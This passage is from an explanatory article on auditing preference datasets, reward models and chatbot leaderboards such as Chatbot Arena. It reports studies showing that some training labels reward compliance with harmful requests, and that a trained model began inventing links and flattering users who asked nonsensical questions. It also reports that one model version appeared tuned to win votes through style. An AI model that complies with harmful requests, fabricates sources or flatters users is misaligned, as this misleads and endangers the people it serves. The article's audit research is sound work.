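| Formality | 90% | 87% |
| Formatting | 86% | 86% |
| Factual accuracy | 85% | 64% |

These figures cover 19 of the models, since the two smallest mostly picked whichever response came second. A model's marks for factual accuracy depend heavily on which response it prefers, while its marks for formality hardly do. The accuracy marks may influence the preference, or the preference may influence the marks. Either way, a rater's accuracy marks will tend to match the choices of any annotator with similar preferences. A program can count words or bold text without this risk, but for accuracy, researchers would need verified answers or human marks.

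### Noticing a trait and caring about it

Cao and colleagues examined whether AI annotators disagree because they judge the responses' attributes differently or because they weigh those attributes differently. When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of an attribute. For one pair of home workout plans, 8 models preferred the first and 11 the second, but all 19 judged the second more specific.

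This agreement depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. Cao and colleagues included an attribute only if each model gave the same answer in both orders, which left 22% of the possible comparisons. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement fell to 69.5%, and across all pairs with a definite choice, models agreed no more often on attributes than on the better response. The overall choices had only one reading, so the filter removed inconsistent answers about attributes but not inconsistent overall choices.

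The evidence for different priorities is better. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted its overall choices from the attributes. They used the majority's attribute marks for every model, so that only the weights could differ. The average correlation between two models' weights was 0.58. These regressions predicted 82% of choices, about the same as regressions that used each model's own marks.

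Estimation error alone would make weights differ somewhat, so Cao and colleagues also simulated 19 models that had identical priorities but kept their own marks. The correlation was 0.94 in the simulation and 0.61 for the real models under the same conditions. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, and Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy than to correctness.

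But differences in models' marks matter too. Replacing a model's marks with another model's, while keeping its own weights, cut the share of choices predicted from 82% to 74%. Replacing the weights instead cut it to 80%. Cao and colleagues warn against using these drops to rank the causes, because the two replacements differ in size.

Explicit weights can also improve a model's labels. Keeping each model's marks and fitting new weights to a dataset's labels raised average agreement with new labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. Three of the four models tested with a prompt listing the six most important attributes improved less than they did with fitted weights for the same six. The fourth did about equally well with either method. A prompt like this doesn't specify how much weight each attribute should get.

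*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) looks for written rules rather than weights. Its CLoVE algorithm explains a model's individual decisions, and its GloVE algorithm summarises those explanations as a rule-based policy for the whole model. The researchers tested this method on seven datasets for detecting harmful content. That task has predefined criteria, so its rules should be easier to write down than those behind an open choice between two chatbot responses.

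### Which principle wins a conflict?

Two annotators may accept the same principles and still choose differently when the principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues measured this on the 15% to 20% of pairs where at least two of their 21 principles favoured different responses. For each annotator, they counted how often principle c won against principle c′ and fitted a priority w for each principle:

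P(annotator sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to principles instead of responses. If an annotator favors "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" in 75% of the cases where the two conflict, and no other conflicts affect the estimates, the two priorities differ by ln 3, or about 1.10.

On the harmless half of HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They ranked helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech near the bottom, as one might expect in a dataset about avoiding harm. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 tended to give the highest priority to supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views.

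The table shows the percentage of pairs of principles that each annotator ranks in the opposite order from people. Zero means the rankings are the same, and a random ranking would average 50%. The standard errors are about 3 to 7 percentage points.

| Annotator | HH-RLHF, harmless half | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model from Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
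| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The two reward models come closest to people overall because Buyl and colleagues trained them on labels from the same datasets. On HH-RLHF, they opposed an uncontested principle in 22% to 23% of pairs, compared with 28.9% for people. This fits the idea that human disagreement is partly random, since training picks up the regular patterns in the labels and averages out much of the rest.

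DeepSeek-V3's result shows how much a ranking depends on the dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DeepSeek-V3 is as close to people as the reward models are, but on HH-RLHF it is no closer than a random order. Buyl and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3, like the people who labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, puts more weight on helpfulness.

Buyl and colleagues also used the reward models to tune chat models, then asked those chat models which responses were better. The tuned Llama 3 8B ranked 71% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from people on HH-RLHF. They take this as a sign that human priorities may not carry over from a reward model to a chat model. But the tuning rewards a chat model for what it writes, not for how it judges responses. Llama 3 8B also opposed uncontested principles about two thirds of the time, both before and after tuning, so it may have been unable to do the task.

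### Values that no annotator taught

A reward model's preferences can also come from sources other than its preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It recorded the reward each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

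To relate these scores to values, the study used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one gave its highest rewards to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love".

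The difference was already present in the language models from which developers had built the reward models. For each word, Christian and colleagues compared Gemma's probability p with Llama's probability q:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The first factor prevents words that neither model would produce from dominating the result. For two small chat versions of the models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 entries, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical data.

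Li and colleagues found that a model's family made little difference to its preferences, but the properties they studied mostly concerned the quality of an answer, such as clarity and errors, which a choice between freedom and love would hardly affect. Their finding that tuning leaves preferences largely intact fits with values that persist from pretraining. One-word answers are very unlike ordinary chatbot responses, so the size of the effect on real pairs is uncertain. Still, a constitution inferred from a reward model's choices could contain a principle that reflects the base model rather than the people who labelled the training data.

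## Auditing alignment datasets

An unwanted preference in a reward model may come from its labels or from the language model underneath, and after training it is hard to tell which. Auditing the dataset first removes some of the doubt. An audit can follow seven steps:

1. List the ways in which the paired responses differ.
2. Infer which of these differences predict the labels.
3. Read the pairs behind any rule that looks suspicious.
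4. Compare the rule with what the developer wants the dataset to teach.
5. Repair the dataset.
6. Retrain the model.
7. Measure whether the unwanted behaviour has gone and whether anything else has changed.

The fourth step depends on what the developer is building. A preference for responses that never refuse is a fault in data for a homework helper, but the developer of a tool for crime novelists may want some of that preference.

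### What the responses let annotators choose between

PRISM and Community Alignment show why an audit starts with the responses. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction, but PRISM sampled its responses independently from many models, while Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately diverse responses to each prompt.

Movva and colleagues found 23 describable differences between responses in PRISM and 31 in Community Alignment, and the two lists have little in common. Responses in PRISM differ, for example, in whether they decline to give an opinion on a controversial topic (20% of pairs), mention being an AI (15%) or consist of just the word "yes" (3%). Responses in Community Alignment differ in whether they offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (27%), recommend places off the beaten path (13%) or focus on luxury (10%).

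A developer could therefore use PRISM to teach a chatbot how to handle a question about abortion, but not to find out whether travellers want luxury. None of the 31 differences in Community Alignment concerns refusals, so a developer can learn little from its labels about when a chatbot should refuse. By contrast, 14% of its pairs differ in how far the responses favour minimalist, budget-friendly choices, so annotators could have shown a preference, but this difference had no effect on which response they chose.

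### One rule, opposite effects

Each dataset has its own list of features, so Movva and colleagues wrote 12 general descriptions to compare preferences across five datasets. GPT-5-mini marked which response fitted each description better in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The researchers then estimated how fitting each description better affected a response's win rate, holding length constant.

Direct answers and structured formatting tend to be preferred in every dataset, but other preferences reverse between datasets. A flippant joke in place of advice raises the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowers it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis, also helps on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of any description. A critical stance that stresses harms helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment. These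 contrasts may reflect differences in topic rather than in annotators' tastes. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects, and the same person may enjoy jokes on Reddit but not in a conversation about abortion.

The conflict over refusals matters most for safety. The table uses features that the same researchers found separately in each dataset, including PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3 (a mix of preference data for training chat models).

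| Dataset | One response... | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points | 15% |

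Developers often train on several datasets at once. Suppose a mixture has equal numbers of Arena and HH-RLHF pairs in which one response refuses. If refusals win 35% of the Arena pairs and 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs, they win 46% overall. A reward model that could learn only one value for refusing would put it at ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16, close to indifference, although Arena voters clearly dislike refusals and HH-RLHF's annotators favour them.

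Real reward models also take the prompt as input, so they could learn both rules and apply each to the kind of prompt it came from. If the Arena pairs mostly involved stories and role-play and the HH-RLHF pairs mostly involved direct questions about crime, the model might reward refusing a direct question and reward answering the same question inside a story. Standard training cannot represent that two groups of annotators disagreed. An auditor who finds such a conflict can keep one dataset's pairs about refusals and drop the other's.

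### Testing a list of suspicious rules

Findeis and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to look for biases in three datasets. They generated 400 candidate principles from 500 PRISM pairs and 500 Arena pairs, then hand-picked those that looked like biases. GPT-4o-mini applied these to about 13,000 labelled pairs: 7,490 from PRISM, 5,115 from Arena and all 648 from AlpacaEval. The table gives each principle's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets. A dash means the principle applied to fewer than 50 pairs.

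| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains redundant information | – | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| uses more formal language | – | 53% (16%) | 62% (5%) |
| feels more casual and friendly | 44% (67%) | 43% (61%) | 41% (75%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| avoids acknowledging the complexity of the issue | – | 38% (10%) | 37% (26%) |
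| promotes divisive political statements | – | 52% (2%) | 39% (7%) |
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | – | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

An accuracy below 50% means annotators tended to choose the response the rule did not predict. They rejected vagueness in all three datasets, but they favored neutrality at the expense of information in PRISM and rejected it on the Arena. Arena voters also seem to like length more than repetition. "Is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" correctly predicted their choice on 57% of the Arena pairs it covered, while "contains redundant information" did so on only 40%.

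Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. Findeis and colleagues note that Arena voters, unlike PRISM's annotators, do not on average reject divisive political statements. But the Arena figure is based on about 92 pairs and has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, so voters may still mildly dislike such statements. Annotators may also prefer a definitive stance simply because they are reacting to chatbots that hedge too much, as the researchers themselves point out.

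The row on casual responses appears to contradict the finding that Arena voters like informality, possibly because the two studies used different rater models and wordings. "Casual and friendly" could describe a warm opening sentence, whereas the other description mentions jokes and emojis. Findeis and colleagues also did not control for length, so casual answers may lose because they tend to be shorter. Applying both wordings to the same pairs, with and without a control for length, would show whether wording or length explains the difference. Until then, neither result is a good reason to change the dataset.

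The search found no direct evidence of bias concerning gender or minorities. The researchers attribute this partly to the small samples and to the method's focus on broadly applicable principles. A bias that affects one pair in 200 would appear in about five of the 1,000 pairs used to generate candidate principles, and clustering could easily discard the resulting principle.

### Counting values in the text

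An audit can also classify the values in a dataset. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, assigning each text one of seven values they had compiled from work in philosophy and related fields. Information seeking was the most common value (37%), followed by wisdom and knowledge (31%). Justice and rights was the least common (3%). The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In a check of 500 results, 84% of the classifier's labels were correct.

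Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets emphasise useful information and neglect values such as justice and well-being. However, the classifier found almost the same mix of values in the chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF. It assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.8% of the chosen texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.76% of both. The audit therefore shows what the conversations are about, not what annotators rewarded. Both texts in a pair contain the same user request, which often determines the category. For example, a question about how to buy a slave counts as justice and rights. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so in long conversations it may not have reached the response that differed.

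These counts are still useful for the first step of an audit, because a model can't learn much about justice from a dataset with few conversations about it. Reading the examples also revealed a disturbing label. A user had asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen response went along with the request by suggesting a new definition of "woman".

This label may still be correct. HH-RLHF's annotators had to pick one of two responses, and the other may have been worse. If so, flipping the label would reward the worse response, and the right fix would be to add a better response.

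### Repairing Chatbot Arena

Movva and colleagues applied the remaining steps to the Arena's rule against refusals. They read the pairs with the most extreme values of the refusal feature and found that one model had declined a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and that users overwhelmingly chose the second model's response. Avoiding sexual content also lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. This effect did not change when they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so annoyance at refusals can't fully explain it.

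For the repair, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained reward models separately on the original and repaired labels, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The original model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Scores on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

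The repair changed only a small share of the votes. The two Arena releases used contained about 240,000 votes before filtering. If half of these remained, the refusal feature would be active in about 19,000 pairs, and 1,000 flips would affect about 5% of them. Most votes against refusals would still be in the data, which may partly explain why the repaired model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong.

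The benchmark tests the reward model's choices, but a developer also needs to know how a chat model behaves after training on those rewards. The chat model might refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Flipping the labels also changes models' Arena rankings.

### Whose preferences remain after the repair?

When an auditor flips a label, the dataset presents the auditor's preference as the user's. This is easy to defend if the user asked for help with a crime, but many of the most extreme refusal pairs involve fiction, where a user can reasonably prefer the story to a refusal. In one pair that Movva and colleagues reprint, the user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy, and the other declined because the story implied harmful acts.

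Removing pairs avoids inventing votes, but it repairs the data less than flipping their labels does. Suppose refusals win 20 of 100 hypothetical pairs and lose 80. Removing 30 of the losses raises the refusals' win rate from 20% to 20/70 = 29%, while flipping the same 30 raises it to 50%. After removal, a reward model also has fewer examples of such requests to learn from and relies more on its base model's existing preferences.

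Reweighting keeps every vote but counts some for less. If each of the 80 losses counts as a quarter of a vote, refusals win 50%, the same as with 30 flips, but anyone can see the weights and undo them. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest finding pairs that already go against a bias and giving them a bigger role. They also suggest relabelling pairs with an edited constitution. Relabelling still replaces the annotators' judgement with the auditor's, but the auditor has to write that judgement down.

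Collecting new human labels is the most expensive of these repairs and the only one that provides new evidence about what people want. Annotators could judge separately which response in each pair is better written and whether the chatbot should have fulfilled the request at all, two questions that an Arena vote combines.

Whether to flip labels depends on what the dataset is for. A company that has already decided which requests its chatbot should refuse can reasonably flip labels that contradict its policy, provided it keeps the originals and discloses the change. Flipping labels in a dataset that is supposed to show what people prefer would falsify the result.

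### Misreading the rule about sustainability

An auditor who saw only that sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment might conclude that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism and flip the labels. A chatbot trained on the flipped labels would then learn to bring up thrift shops when someone asks what to wear to a formal event.

The topic was probably just irrelevant, as Movva and colleagues argue from reading the pairs, and other features support this explanation. Responses also do better when they don't emphasise community ties (20 points), technology (19 points) or an economic angle (14 points). Direct, practical answers that don't turn the question into an ethical or political critique gain 36 points. A model told to write four diverse responses probably adds themes that the user didn't ask for, which is a more plausible explanation than annotators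 objecting to communities, technology and economics all at once.

Irrelevance may not fully explain the dislike, however. The effect of sustainability varied with annotators' political views, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. If irrelevance were the only reason, annotators on the left and right should have disliked the topic about equally, unless the two groups asked about different things.

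An auditor could test the explanation by letting the effect depend on the request:

Pr(first response preferred) = σ(α + β·z + δ·z·m + γ·ℓ).

Here z is the sustainability feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and m is 1 if the user asked about the environment and 0 otherwise. The effect of sustainability is β for ordinary requests and β + δ for environmental ones. If irrelevance is the reason, β should be negative and β + δ should be zero or positive. If the dataset has too few environmental requests to estimate δ, a reward model can't learn the exception either, and the developer should collect more.

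A model can learn the wrong rule from labels in the same way. In HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question lose 14 points. The annotators may only have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn that expressing uncertainty is always bad. Movva and colleagues point out that this fits earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

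### Predicting what training will do

Retraining is the most expensive step of an audit. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated the 378,341 preference pairs behind OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The study found several new behaviours after training but tested repairs for only one, compliance with harmful requests, partly because each test required retraining on the whole dataset.

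Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict the effects of direct preference optimization from the data alone. They used Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 built for later Olmo models. Their method resembles that of Movva and colleagues, but they applied the sparse autoencoder to the internal states of the model they were about to train instead of to general-purpose text embeddings. The features therefore describe distinctions this model already makes.

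The method first groups features that tend to be active together, and groups pairs whose responses cover similar subjects. For each combination it calculates

Δ = (average difference inside the group of pairs) − (average difference outside it),

where the difference is how much more often the features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen responses may be longer and so have more active features throughout the dataset. The researchers keep only results with the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

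They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared its responses before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. One kind often makes up only 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. They compared responses on prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other prompts.

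The audit found pairs in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests, often ones the user presents as fiction. In one, the user describes a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a dealer there. The chosen response goes along with this and the rejected one refuses. After training, the model scored lower on a safety test and was more willing to answer such requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the study, reports similar damage from training on Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues also found that the Tulu 3 labels favour fulfilling prohibited requests by 10 points.

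Other effects would be easy to miss with ordinary tests. The trained model added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented. Its general level of flattery hardly changed, but it began to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. It also became more likely to write a genre of fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish.

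Bhalla and colleagues also tested repairs that leave the labels alone. One changes the reward from r to

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted property and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted property. The model can then attribute the property to the instruction, which the developer later removes. To check that such repairs work, the researchers planted a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training prompts, after which about half of the model's responses on one test suite mentioned them. The repairs greatly reduced the habit. They were less successful with faults that nobody had planted: Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product, says that they only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about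 physics.

Predicting the size of a change is harder than predicting its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) studied training data in general, not just preference labels. In one test, it predicted a 23% rate of an unintended behaviour, but the rate after training was 63%. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings had predicted no change. For one model, the prediction took 708 seconds of computing, compared with 7,371 seconds for training.

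A language model can also read a dataset and guess what training on it will teach. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to list the most likely changes in behaviour and name the feature of the data behind each one. Goodfire argues that this method can only guess what training will teach, while features from the model itself allow a measurement. Giving both methods the same unseen dataset and comparing their predictions with the results of training would test this claim.

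## Auditing public leaderboards

A leaderboard reduces thousands of votes to one score per model, which doesn't show why voters preferred one answer to another. Suppose voters compare models A and B 100 times. In 40 comparisons, one answer is clearly better and voters choose it, giving A 30 wins and B 10. In the other 60, the two answers are equally good, but B's is longer. If voters pick the longer answer in 55% of those 60 comparisons, A wins 30 + 27 = 57 and ranks first. If they pick it in 70%, A wins 30 + 18 = 48 and drops to second, although neither model has changed.

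An audit therefore needs to know which traits the voters reward and which models show those traits.

### What Arena voters rewarded in 2024

Findeis and colleagues scored their 40 traits on 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, with votes from June to August 2024. The table shows the five traits with the highest strength (agreement beyond chance multiplied by coverage) and the five with the lowest.

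| Most rewarded | Strength | Least rewarded | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has more structured formatting | 0.17 | Is more concise | −0.09 |
| Is more verbose | 0.16 | Has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Is more factually correct | 0.11 | Acknowledges own limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Provides more examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| Makes more confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

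Refusals score close to zero only because they are uncommon. Movva and colleagues found a 31-point loss that applies to 16% of pairs, and 0.31 × 0.16 is also about 0.05. Factual correctness ranks third, but this is weak evidence that voters check facts, since the rater model judges that trait poorly.

The same voters' tastes look different when the conversations are sorted by task.

| Trait | Professional emails | CVs and cover letters | Songs |
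|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Is more concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Uses more formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Uses more personal pronouns | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The contrasts in these five traits are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Findeis and colleagues chose the traits that differed most between the tasks, and each task has far fewer than 10,000 pairs. The pattern is still plausible, since people want emails to be short and songs to be long.

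A model's overall rank then depends on what users ask for. If more of them asked for emails, terse models would rise. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the Arena's data in *Who Defines "Best"?* and likewise argue that a single score obscures how models behave on different kinds of prompt. The site, now called Arena, publishes separate rankings for some kinds of prompt. In November 2025 it added eight for occupational fields such as law and medicine, and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts.

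### Which models show the rewarded traits

Feedback Forensics can describe models as well as voters. In 2025 Findeis and colleagues gave six models 500 English prompts from the Arena and compared each answer with one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A positive strength means that the model shows the trait more than GPT-4o does. The last column repeats how strongly Arena voters rewarded the trait.

| Trait | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 | GPT-oss-20b | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena votes, 2024 |
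|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bold and italics | −0.65 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| More verbose | −0.21 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| More structured formatting | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| More concise | 0.34 | −0.07 | −0.41 | −0.02 | −0.39 | −0.42 | −0.09 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 have the style that voters rewarded, and GPT-5 has the opposite one. By a rough calculation, length alone could give Gemini a lead of about 39 points on the Arena's scale over an equally good GPT-4o. If the rater names a more verbose response in nearly every pair, Gemini's answer is the longer one about 85% of the time. The longer answer wins about 58% of Arena votes, so Gemini would win 0.85 × 58% + 0.15 × 42% = 56% of battles. This assumes that voters reward length itself, and not something that tends to come with it.

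The Feedback Forensics web app now compares 27 models with GPT-4o. The additions include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Chat. They also include old models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, so users can follow a company's style over several years. The app still lacks newer models on the Arena, such as GPT-6 Astra.

VibeCheck, the earlier tool by Dunlap and colleagues, uses a language model to find "vibes", perceptible ways in which two models' texts differ, and then measures them. Because it starts without a list of traits, it can find differences that nobody thought to list, but its vibes and scales change, which makes it less suitable for tracking many models.

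### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. At about the same time, Chatbot Arena was ranking an experimental version with a similar name. Users soon reported that the two behaved differently.

Findeis and colleagues had no access to the experimental version, so they used a set of its responses that the Arena's team had published. They gave the same prompts to the public version and had their rater model compare each pair of answers.

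| Stronger in the Arena version | Strength | Weaker in the Arena version | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.97 | Is more concise | −0.75 |
| Uses more bold and italics | 0.96 | Uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| Has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 | More strictly follows the requested format | −0.14 |
| More actively engages with the user | 0.95 | Has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
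| Uses more personal pronouns | 0.94 | Acknowledges own limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |

These differences are very large for two versions of one model. A strength of 0.97 is possible only if the Arena version gave the more verbose answer in at least 97% of pairs. The differences also mostly match what voters reward. Verbosity was the second most rewarded trait in 2024, and concision was among the three least rewarded. The other two were an avoidant tone and admitting limits, on which the two versions barely differ.

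The comparison doesn't show whether Meta designed the experimental version to win votes, or how many votes it won because of its style. Battles between the two versions would have answered the second question. Without them, the best evidence is the ranking recalculated with style held constant.

### Holding style constant

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the Arena, introduced a correction called style control. It adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

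P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, and the four z values are the differences between their answers in length and in the number of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. Each γ measures how much voters respond to the corresponding difference. The new ranking uses only the β values, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style.

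For each feature, z is (a − b)/(a + b), rescaled so that features are comparable, where a and b are the amounts of that feature in the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the three Markdown features exceeded 0.031. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Movva and colleagues also held length constant but found that Markdown adds 19 points to the win rate, which is hard to reconcile with the small LMSYS coefficients. Their single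 feature for formatting as a whole may capture more than separate counts of headers and lists.

The table shows selected ranks before and after the correction. Models can share a rank if their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
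| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Small models lost most. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first.

The correction can also remove credit that a model deserved. A model's general tendency toward long answers hardly affects the length coefficient, because the model's own β absorbs it. The regression estimates this coefficient mainly from prompts on which A's answer is unusually long or short compared with B's. But A's answer may be longer on those prompts because it contains more useful content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute to length some of the votes that the reasoning earned.

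In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the leaderboard regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji count had almost no effect of its own. The coefficients for tone were also small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length.

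Without any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Correctness may contribute to this. In LMArena's "very negative" example, the model bluntly and correctly calls a question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge nonsense. In its "negative" example, the model quibbles with the wording of a riddle and then gets it wrong.

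Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, uses a similar regression for its own leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. Users of its chat app occasionally compare an answer from the model they are talking to with one from a rival. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the rival's won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, which fits its verbose style in the comparison with GPT-4o.

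Two months after the launch, Gu (2025) reported that Showdown's users ranked GPT-5 (not GPT-5 Chat, which led at the launch) significantly lower than other models. GPT-5's short, plain answers are an obvious possible reason, but they can't be the whole reason if the result already includes Showdown's corrections for length and Markdown.

### Overruling votes for unsafe answers

Movva and colleagues corrected the Arena's scores differently, by reversing votes in which users had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, as they had done to repair the training data. When they recalculated the ranking, the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even contest into one it wins 66% of the time, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five ranks.

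Style control keeps every vote and estimates how voters would have chosen between answers of equal length. The safety adjustment overrides voters' choices, so the adjusted score reflects both their preferences and the auditor's policy.

Dropping the disputed votes would be a milder correction than reversing them, as it is for training data. Suppose a model wins 500 of 1,000 battles against equally strong rivals, and 100 of its losses are refusals of dangerous requests. Without those 100 battles, it wins 500 of 900, or 56%, which raises its rating by about 39 points. Reversing them gives it 600 wins out of 1,000 and raises its rating by about 70 points. An auditor who only wants to stop rewarding unsafe answers can drop the votes, since reversing them also gives credit for refusing.

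### When is a rewarded trait a bias?

Some influences on votes are plainly biases, such as where an answer appears on the screen. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now adds a term for each effect to the regression.

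Clear headings in a CV are different because they improve the CV. Voters did not like long emails, so they don't simply like long answers. Some of the reward for length therefore reflects what suits the task, but a single length coefficient for all prompts makes the same adjustment for songs and emails. In August 2025, Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for its ranking of models with web search, after noticing that style affected votes differently in that ranking.

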